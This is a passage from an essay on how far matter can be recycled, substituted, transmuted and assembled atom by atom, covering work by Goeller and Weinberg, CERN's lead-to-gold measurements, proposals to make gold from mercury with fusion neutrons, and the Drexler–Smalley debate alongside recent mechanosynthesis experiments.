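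Georgescu-Roegen had a better argument about equipment. He pointed out that a membrane and piston give a general way to separate mixed gases, but nobody had devised anything similar for liquids or solids. Mayumi accepts this. Each element has its own chemistry, so practical methods vary and often take many steps. Mayumi therefore suggests measuring the degradation of matter by the matter and energy needed to restore it with present technology. This measure is useful for an economist, but its value falls whenever somebody invents a better process, so it can't support a permanent physical limit.

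The fourth law is most nearly true of the last traces. Suppose a plant has removed 90 per cent of the copper from a mixture. The remaining copper is ten times more dilute, so the minimum work needed to extract the next mole is higher by *RT* ln 10, or 5.7 kJ. After 99 per cent has been removed, it is higher by another 5.7 kJ. These increases are small, and the average over all the copper is only *RT*, or 2.5 kJ per mole, above the minimum for the first mole. But if the plant uses a fixed amount of energy on every kilogram of mixture, the next kilogram of copper takes ten times as much energy as the first after 90 per cent has been removed, and a hundred times as much after 99 per cent. The operator would do better to get copper elsewhere long before extracting the last atom.

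But the leftovers do not have to keep growing. If an economy scatters 10 tonnes of copper a year and recovers 1 per cent of its waste heap each year, the heap will grow to 1,000 tonnes and then stop, because recovery will match the losses. This is one way to understand the 1999 paper's other condition, that a stable recycling system needs a large stockpile of inactive material. No copper is lost for good, but some of it is always out of use, and owners should subtract that part from the conversion yield.

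### The age of substitutability

Owners who can't recover enough of one element may be able to use another. H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued for this in a lecture in Eindhoven, *Age of substitutability (1975)*, and in a paper in *Science* the following year. In the lecture, they used mercury as their example of a metal that might run out. They argued that with enough energy, a society could live almost entirely on practically inexhaustible materials, such as iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass and cement, with little loss in its standard of living.

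This is an early form of the convertibility claim, restricted to ordinary industry. Its exceptions were phosphorus, a few trace elements that farming needs, and the fossil hydrocarbons used as fuel.

According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Metals*, makers of integrated circuits used twelve elements in 1980 and now use more than sixty. Many modern alloys contain five or more elements. *Alloy information helps prioritize material criticality lists* gives examples ranging from stainless steels to the nickel alloys in jet engines. Every group of alloys it covers includes at least one metal that some government considers critical, meaning important and at risk of short supply.

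In the most direct test of substitution, Thomas Graedel of Yale, with Harper, Nassar and Reck (2013), assessed possible substitutes for 62 metals in their major uses. For a dozen of the metals, the substitutes were inadequate or did not seem to exist. None of the 62 had an excellent substitute for every major use. *Mining of primary raw materials as the critical foundation of 'sustainable' metals* warns that even an alloy chosen to reduce dependence on critical materials may contain one that later becomes scarce.

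Recycling has not made up for this. The recycling rate for indium, a metal used in flat screens, was below 1 per cent in 2011, according to the chemistry magazine C&EN. More recently, *Sustainable metals*, a review from a Royal Society meeting, describes most metal recycling as downcycling, in which the recovered metal is less pure and goes into less demanding products. It lists the balance between energy use and purity as an open question.

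These results are weaker evidence against Goeller and Weinberg than they seem, because their claim was about what a society could do if it had to, and manufacturers have mostly not had to. Manufacturers use sixty elements because they can buy them, and they throw indium away because recovering it often costs more than it is worth. Graedel's team judged replacements against present products, which engineers had designed around the original metals. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* points to longer-term signs that producers can change how they combine materials, since average productivity has grown while resource prices have stayed fairly stable. This is not conclusive either, because new ore discoveries could also have kept prices stable.

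### Substitution by function

Most goals call for a function such as strength, conduction or computation, and leave the choice of material open. *Endangering the integrity of science by misusing unvalidated models and untested assumptions* argues that people want "solutions to functions" from any material that living things do not need, and can get them from another material or a different technology.

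Aluminium can replace copper in electrical wiring, for example. It conducts about 60 per cent as well as copper of the same thickness, so an aluminium cable has to be thicker, but it still weighs only half as much. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. Melting enough average rock to supply half a kilogram of it would take about 31 MJ, and splitting the aluminium from its oxygen would take roughly another 25 MJ in present smelters. The total is less than a thousandth of the 83,000 MJ needed just to melt enough rock to supply the equivalent kilogram of copper.

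The substitute is not always a common element. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* distinguishes replacing an element within a compound from replacing the whole compound in a device. An example of the second is replacing indium oxide in a transistor with platinum diselenide, which could carry charge about equally well. That would help a manufacturer short of indium, but platinum is rarer than indium in the Earth's crust, so it would be a poor choice for planet-scale construction.

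Researchers are still learning how well common elements can replace scarce ones. Ayres wrote in 2005 that silicon solar cells seemed limited to an efficiency of about 20 per cent, and that the best cells needed scarce elements, especially indium. The best silicon cells have since passed 27 per cent. *Discovery of Sustainable Energy Materials Via the Machine‐Learned Material Space* uses machine learning to map materials by their optical properties, which helps researchers look for alternatives to those containing rare or toxic elements. A mature civilisation would probably know of many substitutes that nobody has found yet, though for some functions the best common material may always be worse than the best rare one.

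An unaligned AI that started with the same rock would face the same penalty, so people would fall behind only if their proxy had scattered its share of the rare elements or put it into mixtures that were hard to separate. Manufactured goods are often a richer source than rock. Circuit boards, for example, can contain 10 to 20 per cent copper, compared with 0.9 per cent in typical ore. A proxy can make its goods easier to separate again by using few alloys, putting scarce elements in removable parts and recording where they are.

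### Goals that name a substance

Fossil hydrocarbons look like the least serious of Goeller and Weinberg's exceptions for a civilisation with plenty of energy. Ayres saw no plausible substitute for them as raw materials for chemicals, but carbon and hydrogen are common elements, and chemists have known since the early twentieth century how to make methane from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The process uses more energy than the methane gives back, so it can supply materials but not energy.

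All known life needs phosphorus, and *The role of transdisciplinarity for mineral economics and mineral resource management* describes it as impossible to substitute in food production. It is also hard to recover once farmers have spread it, because soil quickly traps it in insoluble compounds. Ayres thought the known ore would last a couple of hundred years. An earlier forecast said supplies would run out before the end of the twenty-first century. Resources for the Future's *A worst case approach to mineral availability* replied to that forecast, attributing such fears partly to confusion over what forecasters mean by their terms.

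Even so, phosphorus is not rare. It makes up 0.09 per cent of the Earth's crust, about fifteen times as much as copper, and, judging from meteorites, a similar share of asteroids. A human body contains about 0.7 kg. If each person needed a thousand times that amount for crops, soil and other species, the asteroid belt would contain enough for about 400,000 times the present population. People who wanted to remain biological would need phosphorus, but they would probably run short of other things first.

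Some goals require a particular element for reasons unrelated to its function. Someone who wants a gold wedding ring is unlikely to accept a gold-coloured alloy. Gold makes up about 4 parts per billion of the crust, so a kilogram is spread through some 250,000 tonnes of average rock. The owners would have to extract it or make it from another element by nuclear reaction. A proxy can't know which elements its owners will refuse to substitute, so it has a reason to sort its furnace waste as far as is practical and store it instead of scattering it.

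## Changing elements and turning matter into energy

If a stock of matter lacks an element that has no adequate substitute, its owners can still make that element from others by nuclear reactions. Nuclear reactions can also release millions of times more energy per kilogram than chemical fuels. The stock's composition therefore affects both what its owners can build and how much energy they can get from it.

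### Why chemistry cannot change elements

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Gold has 79, mercury has 80 and lead has 82. Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's electrons but do not change the nucleus. Breaking one carbon–carbon bond takes about 3.6 electronvolts (eV), whereas pulling one proton or neutron out of a typical nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts (MeV), roughly two million times as much. An atom in a furnace at 2,000 K has an average energy of about a quarter of an electronvolt, so heating lead in a furnace will never turn it into gold.

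According to the Wigner Research Centre for Physics in Hungary, physicists can turn nearly any element into another by firing fast particles at nuclei, but the energy needed makes this far too expensive for industry.

### Which changes release energy

A nucleus holds together because its protons and neutrons, called nucleons, attract each other through the strong nuclear force. Its binding energy is the energy needed to pull them all apart, and the same amount is released when they join.

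The strong force binds protons and neutrons (nucleons) only when they are close together. In a small nucleus, most nucleons are near the surface and have few neighbours, so the binding is weak. In a very large nucleus, the protons' electric repulsion builds up because it acts across the whole nucleus. Nuclei around the size of iron and nickel are the most tightly bound. Joining light nuclei (fusion) or splitting heavy ones (fission) releases energy when the nucleons become more tightly bound and consumes energy when they become less so.

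The table gives the binding energy per nucleon and the energy that a kilogram of each material would release if it all turned into iron. The last column allows for neutrons being slightly heavier than protons. One terajoule (TJ) is a million MJ.

| Material | Binding energy per nucleon | Energy released on becoming iron |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0 | 800 TJ/kg |
| Helium | 7.07 MeV | 163 TJ/kg |
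| Carbon | 7.68 MeV | 104 TJ/kg |
| Oxygen | 7.98 MeV | 76 TJ/kg |
| Silicon | 8.45 MeV | 30 TJ/kg |
| Iron | 8.79 MeV | 0 |
| Gold | 7.92 MeV | 89 TJ/kg |
| Uranium-235 | 7.59 MeV | 121 TJ/kg |

The last column also gives the least energy needed to make a kilogram of each material from iron. For gold this is 89 TJ. Melting the 250,000 tonnes of average rock that contain a kilogram of gold would take roughly 400 TJ, even if no heat escaped, so a perfectly efficient machine could make gold from iron with less than a quarter of that energy. No known process comes close to that efficiency.

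### Gold from lead at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides beams of lead nuclei in its Large Hadron Collider. When two nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light, each one's electric field acts on the other like a brief, intense pulse of light. The pulse can knock out protons and neutrons, and a lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold.

*Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV* (ALICE Collaboration, 2024) measured how often this happens. Detectors 112.5 metres from the collision point counted the ejected particles in about two million events. The cross-section (a measure of how likely a reaction is) for losing three protons and at least one neutron, which turns lead into gold, was 6.8 ± 2.2 barns. The cross-section for actual collisions between the nuclei is 7.67 barns, so gold forms about as often as the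 nuclei hit each other.

But the quantities are tiny. CERN estimated a peak rate of about 89,000 gold nuclei a second at ALICE in its 2025 announcement, *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*. The collider's four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, weighing 29 picograms (trillionths of a gram) in total. Jowett (2025), in *Alchemy by pure light*, gives a current peak of 280,000 a second for all the experiments together. At that rate, making one gram would take more than 300 million years.

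No one could have collected the gold either. Jowett explains that most of it was in unstable forms that last about a minute, and that it hit the beam pipe or other equipment within tens of milliseconds. Gold-197, the only stable kind, forms only if a lead nucleus also loses eight neutrons, which rarely happens. The team inferred the gold's presence from the protons and neutrons that the detectors recorded. The purified lead that CERN uses costs more by weight than gold.

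### Gold from mercury in a fusion reactor

Mercury is a more promising starting point because it has only one more proton than gold. Physicists at Harvard made gold from it in 1940 by bombarding it with fast neutrons. Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, propose doing this on an industrial scale, using a design they simulated on a computer. All three work for Marathon Fusion, a San Francisco start-up.

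The reactor would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and each fusion would release a neutron with 14.1 MeV. If this neutron hits a nucleus of mercury-198, it can knock out another neutron and leave mercury-197. This requires a neutron with at least about 9 MeV, more than nearly all neutrons from fission have. The mercury-197 then decays into stable gold with a half-life of 64 hours, as a proton in each nucleus captures an electron and becomes a neutron.

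The plant would need such a reaction even if nobody wanted gold. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus, which the plant has to replace by letting a neutron hit lithium. Some neutrons always escape or hit something else, so one neutron per fusion is not enough. The physicist Karl Lackner explained to the Max Planck Society that reactors can use lead or beryllium to multiply the neutrons, and that mercury would also multiply them, with gold as a by-product. The reaction with mercury consumes energy, but the fusion supplies it and the plant could still generate electricity.

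In the main simulation, a plant producing 1.5 gigawatts of heat makes 2.95 tonnes of gold a year and 1.19 tritium nuclei for every one it burns. It needs 622 tonnes of mercury-198, less than half a per cent of which becomes gold each year. The gold contains traces of a radioactive form, and Rutkowski and colleagues calculate that an ounce would need nearly 18 years in storage to become less radioactive than a banana.

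Only a tenth of natural mercury is mercury-198. Parisi and Azad (2026), in *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors*, show by calculation that most of the rest could become gold too, by losing several neutrons one at a time. The average wait for each step is

*τ* = 1/(*σφ*),

where *σ* is the cross-section and *φ* is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. With their cross-section of 1.5 barns, each step takes about 210 years at the 10¹⁴ neutrons typical of designs that confine the fuel with magnets. At 10¹⁶, which they think designs that compress small fuel pellets could reach, it takes 2.1 years, and about 93 per cent of a batch of natural mercury would become gold within 30 years.

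In October 2026, Marathon Fusion (2026) announced that an experiment the previous month had used fusion neutrons to turn mercury into stable gold, at ten times CERN's record. EconoTimes' *Marathon Fusion Claims Mercury-to-Gold Test, but Gives No Yield* (2026) notes that the company did not give an amount or say which record it meant. Euronews' *Turning mercury into gold?* (2026) treats it as a record for the rate of production. Ten times ALICE's peak rate would be 890,000 gold nuclei a second, or about 9 billionths of a gram in a year of continuous running.

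The company is building a reactor with a planned fusion power of one kilowatt, which would make about 2 grams of gold a year at the simulated plant's yield. Matching the world's gold mines, which produced about 3,670 tonnes in 2025, would take plants with a total fusion power of about 1,800 gigawatts. The experiment supports the physics of the proposal, which was hardly in doubt after 1940, but provides little evidence about whether a large plant would work.

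### Rare elements and bulk materials

A civilisation with a complete Dyson swarm could make rare elements in large amounts even if its methods were very inefficient. If the swarm turned a third of the Sun's light into power and its machines used a thousand times the minimum energy needed to make gold from iron, they could still make more than a million tonnes of gold a second. This assumes that somebody has found a way to do it and to get rid of the heat.

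Suppose owners with a large stock of iron from Mercury wanted carbon in bulk, perhaps to make diamond. Iron makes up about 70 per cent of the planet, and turning all of it into carbon would take the Sun's entire output for about 2,000 years, even with perfect efficiency. Lifting the whole planet apart would take only 79 minutes of that output. The owners would do much better to fetch carbon from somewhere else, since even lifting it out of Jupiter takes less than a fifty-thousandth of the energy needed to make it from iron.

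At technological maturity, transmutation can therefore remove most shortages of rare elements, but it does not make bulk materials interchangeable. A proxy that gathers several common elements gives its owners more options than one that gathers the same mass of iron alone.

### What *E* = *mc*² allows

By Einstein's equation, a kilogram of any material has an energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ J, as much as humanity uses in a little over an hour. The equation does not imply that a process exists that can release all of this energy.

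The obstacle to turning ordinary matter entirely into energy is that the total number of protons and neutrons, counting each antiparticle as minus one, stays the same in every process anyone has observed. A proton can turn into a neutron, but neither can turn into light on its own. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay, but physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing it happen.

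Nuclear reactions can therefore release only differences in binding energy. Each nucleon has a rest energy of about 939 MeV, and the binding energy per nucleon never exceeds 8.8 MeV, so fission and fusion can only ever release less than 1 per cent of the fuel's mass as energy. The table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for uranium fission and deuterium–tritium fusion.

| Process | Share of mass released | Energy per kilogram | Status |
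|---|---|---|---|
| Burning hydrogen in oxygen | 0.00000002% | 16 MJ | Routine |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.092% | 83 TJ | Used in power stations |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion | 0.375% | 340 TJ | Done in experiments and weapons |
| Hydrogen to helium | 0.71% | 640 TJ | Happens in stars |
| Hydrogen all the way to iron | 0.89% | 800 TJ | Happens in stages in massive stars |
| Matter falling into a black hole | 6% to 42% | 5,100 to 38,000 TJ | Seen in nature |
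| Hawking radiation | Up to 100% | 90,000 TJ | Never observed |

Stopping at helium already gives four-fifths of the energy available from hydrogen.

### Black holes and antimatter

Black holes can release more energy through gravity. Gas spiralling towards a black hole forms a disc, which friction heats until it shines. The gas must lose energy to move inwards, and it radiates much of this away before it falls in. For a black hole that is not spinning, general relativity limits the energy released to 1 − √(8/9), or 5.7 per cent, of the gas's mass. For one spinning as fast as possible, the limit is 1 − 1/√3, or 42 per cent. Radiation from the disc probably keeps real black holes spinning slightly slower than that, which lowers the limit to about 30 per cent.

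In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, Sandberg suggested that a civilisation could live on this energy after the stars had burned out. Any matter can supply it, even iron. But it would not help a civilisation confined to the solar system, because the nearest known black hole is more than 1,500 light-years away.

Hawking radiation could in theory do better still. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes slowly emit particles and lose mass. If this is right, a black hole made from ordinary matter would eventually turn nearly all of it into radiation, and the number of protons and neutrons would not be conserved after all. But a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, so people would need a tiny one to get useful power.

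A black hole with a mass of a million tonnes would evaporate within a few decades, releasing energy very quickly. Making one would mean squeezing that much matter or energy into a space hundreds of times smaller than a proton, and keeping it going would mean pushing in new matter against the outgoing radiation. Some of the output would be neutrinos, which would be very hard to use because they pass through almost anything. Nobody knows how to do any of this, so it would be unwise to count on it when estimating what a stock of rock is worth.

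Antimatter releases all its mass as energy when it meets ordinary matter, but there is no natural stockpile of it. Making a kilogram of antimatter also makes a kilogram of matter, and takes at least 1.8 × 10¹⁷ J. Annihilating the antimatter with a kilogram of matter returns at most that much energy. Antimatter can therefore store energy, as a battery does, but cannot be a source of it.

Antimatter would be a very light battery, which matters for spacecraft. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how heavy a probe would have to be to slow a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light to rest. The probe would weigh 31 tonnes with fission, 20 kg with fusion, and only 79 grams with antimatter, even though they assume that the antimatter rocket would be only 18.5 per cent efficient.

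### Hydrogen as fuel and iron as ash

Two stocks of equal mass can therefore have very different uses. Owners of a kilogram of hydrogen could in principle fuse it into helium, carbon, oxygen or iron, and get energy at every step. Owners of a kilogram of iron can build with it, but they can't get any energy from it by fusion or fission, and turning it back into hydrogen would take at least 800 TJ. A proxy that fuses hydrogen early makes a choice for the owners, who can reverse it only by using at least as much energy as the fusion released.

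The exception is near a black hole, where iron and hydrogen would release about the same share of their mass as they fell towards it. Fusing the hydrogen first would release only an extra 0.89 per cent, so hydrogen would lose most of its special value as a fuel for a civilisation with access to a black hole.

Without one, hydrogen is valuable but slow to use. For two ordinary hydrogen nuclei to fuse, one proton has to turn into a neutron at the moment they meet, which is extremely unlikely. A typical proton in the Sun's core takes billions of years to fuse, and a cubic metre of the core gives off only a few hundred watts. Deuterium already contains the neutron and fuses far more easily, but it is scarce. Sandberg pointed out in the same interview that most of it dates from the Big Bang and that it is gradually being used up.

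The largest supply of fuel nearby is the Sun. It has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kg, about 70 per cent of which is hydrogen. Fusing all of that into helium would release

0.7 × (2 × 10³⁰ kg) × 0.0071 × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 9 × 10⁴⁴ J,

or about 10⁴⁵ J for a star of this kind. Going all the way to iron would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10⁴⁵ J. At its present brightness, the Sun would take more than 70 billion years to emit the lower figure, so collecting all its light for a thousand years would use up only about a hundred-millionth of the fuel.

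The Sun will never fuse most of this hydrogen if left alone. It fuses hydrogen only in its core, and it will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, after using roughly a tenth of its supply. It will later blow much of the remaining hydrogen into space. A civilisation could save this hydrogen by removing gas from the Sun and storing it in balls, each lighter than about 13 Jupiters so that not even its deuterium would fuse. Storing the whole Sun this way would take about 80 balls.

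Lifting all that gas against the Sun's gravity would take about 7 × 10⁴¹ J, less than a thousandth of the energy the gas could release through fusion. But the Sun takes almost 60 million years to emit 7 × 10⁴¹ J, so the work would be very slow unless the civilisation could fuse some of the hydrogen in its own reactors.

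## Building new things atom by atom

Once the owners have sorted their elements, they need machines to build things from them. If the machines can only make mirrors, the owners can't turn the elements into dwellings. The more kinds of things the machines can build, the more choice the owners have. In the extreme case, one machine could build anything, including copies of itself.

### Von Neumann's constructor

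The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a machine that can copy itself in the late 1940s and early 1950s. He first imagined a robot on a lake, picking up floating spare parts such as girders, sensors and cutting tools and joining them together. This was too vague for mathematics, so he replaced the lake with an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and a fixed rule changes its state according to the states of its neighbours.

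In this grid, von Neumann designed a pattern called a universal constructor, which reads a coded description from a row of squares, called a tape, and builds the pattern described. To let the constructor reproduce, he used the tape twice. The constructor first follows it as instructions for building a new machine, and a copier then duplicates it square by square, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new machine. Because the tape is copied this way, it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Cells use DNA in much the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it letter by letter.

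Even in this simple world, the "universal" constructor cannot build every pattern. It can only build patterns that stay inactive until it has finished them. In 1962, the mathematician Edward Moore proved that grids like von Neumann's have patterns that no earlier pattern can lead to. These can exist only if they are there at the start, so no constructor can build them.

### Living cells

Cells are the only self-copying builders anyone has observed. In a bacterium, a ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) joins up to about 20 amino acids a second in the order that a gene specifies. There are 20 standard amino acids, so even a short protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Cells could make a huge number of these, but they can't make steel objects such as spoons.

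Proteins help cells make wood, bone, shell and small magnetic crystals. A bacterium in rich broth can build a copy of all its machinery from simple chemicals in about 20 minutes.

Cells also show how much error correction can achieve. The enzyme that copies DNA picks a wrong letter about once in every 100,000 letters. Proofreading and repair then cut the rate to one in a billion or lower. Ribosomes do less checking and get about one amino acid wrong in every few thousand. That is accurate enough because most proteins are only a few hundred amino acids long and the cell can replace the bad ones.

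### Drexler's design

Eric Drexler proposed machines, called molecular assemblers, that would build as precisely as cells but from a wider range of materials. In a 2003 open letter, he described them as devices that guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. Forming or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning molecules is called mechanosynthesis.

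Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes the engineering in detail. Small, stiff machines in a vacuum would carry reactive groups of atoms and press them against a workpiece at chosen points. Conveyors would repeat the same few reactions on large numbers of identical parts, and programmable arms would do the more varied work. Larger machines would then join small parts into bigger ones, until the product was large enough to pick up.

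Heat makes everything at this scale shake. If an arm's tip has stiffness *k*ₛ, it typically wanders from its target by

*x* = √(*kT*/*k*ₛ).

Drexler designed an arm about 100 nanometres tall, made of roughly four million atoms, with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre. At room temperature, heat would displace its tip by about 0.013 nanometres, less than a tenth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Bending the arm far enough to reach a neighbouring site, perhaps 0.1 nanometres off target, would take an energy of ½*k*ₛ*x*², or about 30 times *kT*. The chance of heat supplying that much energy at a given moment is roughly *e*⁻³⁰, or one in 10¹³. A stiff enough arm could therefore work at room temperature and almost never miss because of heat.

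Drexler estimated that each device could perform more than a million operations a second. A factory of such devices could build a one-kilogram object, or a copy of itself, in less than three hours. One example in the book is a desktop machine weighing about a kilogram that would make a kilogram of product an hour and give off a little over a kilowatt of waste heat. This heat comes to about 4 MJ per kilogram of product, less than half the energy needed to lift a kilogram off Mercury.

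A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them two at a time takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ placements. Drexler's estimate of 4 MJ comes to one electronvolt per placement, while breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes 3.6 electronvolts. His estimate therefore assumes that the machines would waste little of the energy that passes through them. No one has built such a machine, so the estimates are based on calculation.

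### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that these machines could not work. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley's claim that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". An atom forming a bond also interacts with the atoms around it. Smalley thought that a machine would need a finger to control each of these atoms, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit because they are made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off at its destination.

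Drexler replied that the design had no such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive group, the workpiece would hold the atoms that group was meant to join, and the shape and stiffness of both would leave the reaction only one easy path. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without gripping every atom. A designer would choose a group that bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, so that the tool would release it.

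*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) is an exchange of letters between the two in the chemistry magazine C&EN. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes need water and that chemistry in water could not produce materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that the proposed machinery would work without water and use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes. Neither side had an experiment that could settle the dispute. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. That is weak evidence against the claim, because scientists can have many reasons for staying out of a public quarrel.

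The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) was the first of the regular reviews of the US nanotechnology programme that Congress had requested. It accepted that people could calculate in theory how well systems that build things atom by atom would perform. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that these systems would eventually achieve. Nor could anyone confidently predict how complex or how perfect the products would be, or which line of research would lead to such systems. It recommended funding researchers who could link their models to experiments.

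This was a sensible conclusion. For example, the calculation about the arm shows that heat would rarely push the tip to the wrong site, but only an experiment could show that the right reaction happens once the tip arrives.

### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

The most relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. The experiments use an unusual version of the scanning tunnelling microscope. Normally this instrument moves a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface. A small electric current crosses the gap and changes so steeply with distance that it reveals individual atoms. The needle can also push atoms around, but experimenters rarely know exactly which atoms are at its tip, so they can't control its chemistry well.

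*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that swaps the usual positions of the sharp tip and the flat surface. The moving part ends in a flat silicon crystal tens of nanometres across, where the building takes place. The sharp points are molecules standing on a second silicon surface opposite. Each molecule has three legs that bond to that surface, a rigid cage for a body, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. It works as both a microscope tip and a chemical tool, and because chemists designed it, the experimenters know what it is made of.

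In their first test, the team removed single hydrogen atoms from the silicon crystal. A voltage knocked the iodine off a tool and left a highly reactive carbon atom at its end. The team lined up this carbon atom with a chosen hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero and moved the two sides together. If nothing happened, they tried again 50 trillionths of a metre closer. According to their calculations, moving the hydrogen from the silicon to the tool releases about 2 eV, but a barrier of about 1.2 eV blocks the move while the gap is wide. At the experiment's temperature of 4.4 K, *kT* is only 0.0004 eV, far too little for heat to carry the hydrogen over the barrier. Closing the gap removes the barrier. The method worked in 27 of 28 trials.

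In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same tool to add atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They first stripped two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, leaving two reactive sites, one on each side of a shallow trough. They then pressed the tool's two carbon atoms against one site and pulled the tool away. The bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the carbon pair bent over and bonded to the other site as well. With a fresh tool, the team could place a second pair next to the first, or on top of it to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

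In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on silicon with no hydrogen on it. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out. The team then made a tool specifically for removing silicon, and it never left its carbon behind. To make it, they replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with another carbon atom, which grips the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs.

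| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair, next to the finished chain | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
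| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The four carbon steps make two chains side by side, eight atoms in all. Multiplying their success rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four without a mistake. The largest carbon pattern, an X made of nine separate pairs, has 18 atoms. On silicon, the redesigned tool removed about ten atoms in a row to cut an L shape. Even a hundred straight successes would leave some doubt about the true rate, since a tool that failed 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving them.

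The teams identified each structure by comparing its image with simulations and by checking how the tool's images of the surface changed after a reaction, because they could not tell which elements the finished atoms were just by looking at them. The company's *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (Cowie and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It reports that a different route to two-carbon units on silicon, which uses electrons to strip hydrogen from gas molecules stuck to the surface, gives the same structure. The molecules land at random, though, so this route gives no control over position.

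### What the experiments answer

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a blog post for people interested in cryonics, argues that these results make the two finger problems matters of design rather than fundamental barriers. This seems right for stickiness, because the tool held its carbon until it reached the chosen site and then released it in over 90% of attempts. Swapping one atom in the redesigned tool made it hold on every time. The experiments also took place in a high vacuum, so precise chemistry does not need water.

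The evidence against the fat-finger objection is slightly weaker. A single tool was enough to guide each reaction, contrary to what Smalley expected, but the success rate was lowest at the most crowded site. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool sometimes bonded to the finished chain instead of the pair beside it, or that the new chain joined its neighbour. With only 32 attempts, the true rate could be between 68 and 93 per cent, so the drop might be due to chance. If the drop is real, building a solid block would be harder than the flat patterns suggest, because almost every site in a block is crowded.

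The failures are also relevant to Drexler's error estimates. Near 4 K, a stiff arm would hardly shake, yet about 7 per cent of the first carbon placements still failed. Across all four kinds of carbon placement, the tool took a stray hydrogen atom in nine of 351 attempts. The team's possible explanations include a tool that bends sideways, small errors in alignment, and hydrogen crossing the gap by quantum tunnelling. Low temperature does not remove any of these causes, so future designers will have to deal with them separately.

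All three experiments also used up a tool molecule with each placement, so an operator had to find a fresh, upright one every time. Nobody has yet shown how to refill a used molecule, and nobody has used mechanosynthesis to make a working machine part, let alone a machine that could place atoms itself.

### From 18 atoms to a kilogram

A machine making one placement a second would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ years to build a kilogram of carbon, almost 60 million times the age of the universe. Even at Drexler's million placements a second, it would need 800 billion years. Smalley calculated in 2001 that a single device placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material.

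Making useful amounts requires a huge number of devices working at once. To make a kilogram in an hour, a factory would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ devices, each making a million placements a second. If the whole factory weighed a kilogram, each device and its share of the supporting equipment could contain about 7 billion atoms. That is far more than the four million in Drexler's arm, so the design at least has room for conveyors, motors and computers.

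The number of devices to be made isn't absurd in itself, because chip factories have already produced more than 10²² transistors. But a transistor has no moving parts and does not have to be perfect to the atom. Alternatively, the devices could copy themselves. If a single device and all its copies kept replicating, there would be more than 7 × 10¹⁵ of them after 53 doublings. At Drexler's rate of one doubling in just under three hours, this would take about six days. A fixed factory could do this by making parts for a larger factory, using materials and instructions from outside, so the devices would not have to roam free and feed themselves as they do in popular stories about nanotechnology.

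Accuracy is a more difficult problem than speed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *N* steps without an error is

*P* = *p*ᴺ.

If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a 100-step product comes out perfect about once in 1,400 tries. A builder who abandoned each attempt at the first mistake would make about 20,000 placements for every perfect product. If the builder could spot and undo every mistake before going on, it would take only about 108 placements on average.

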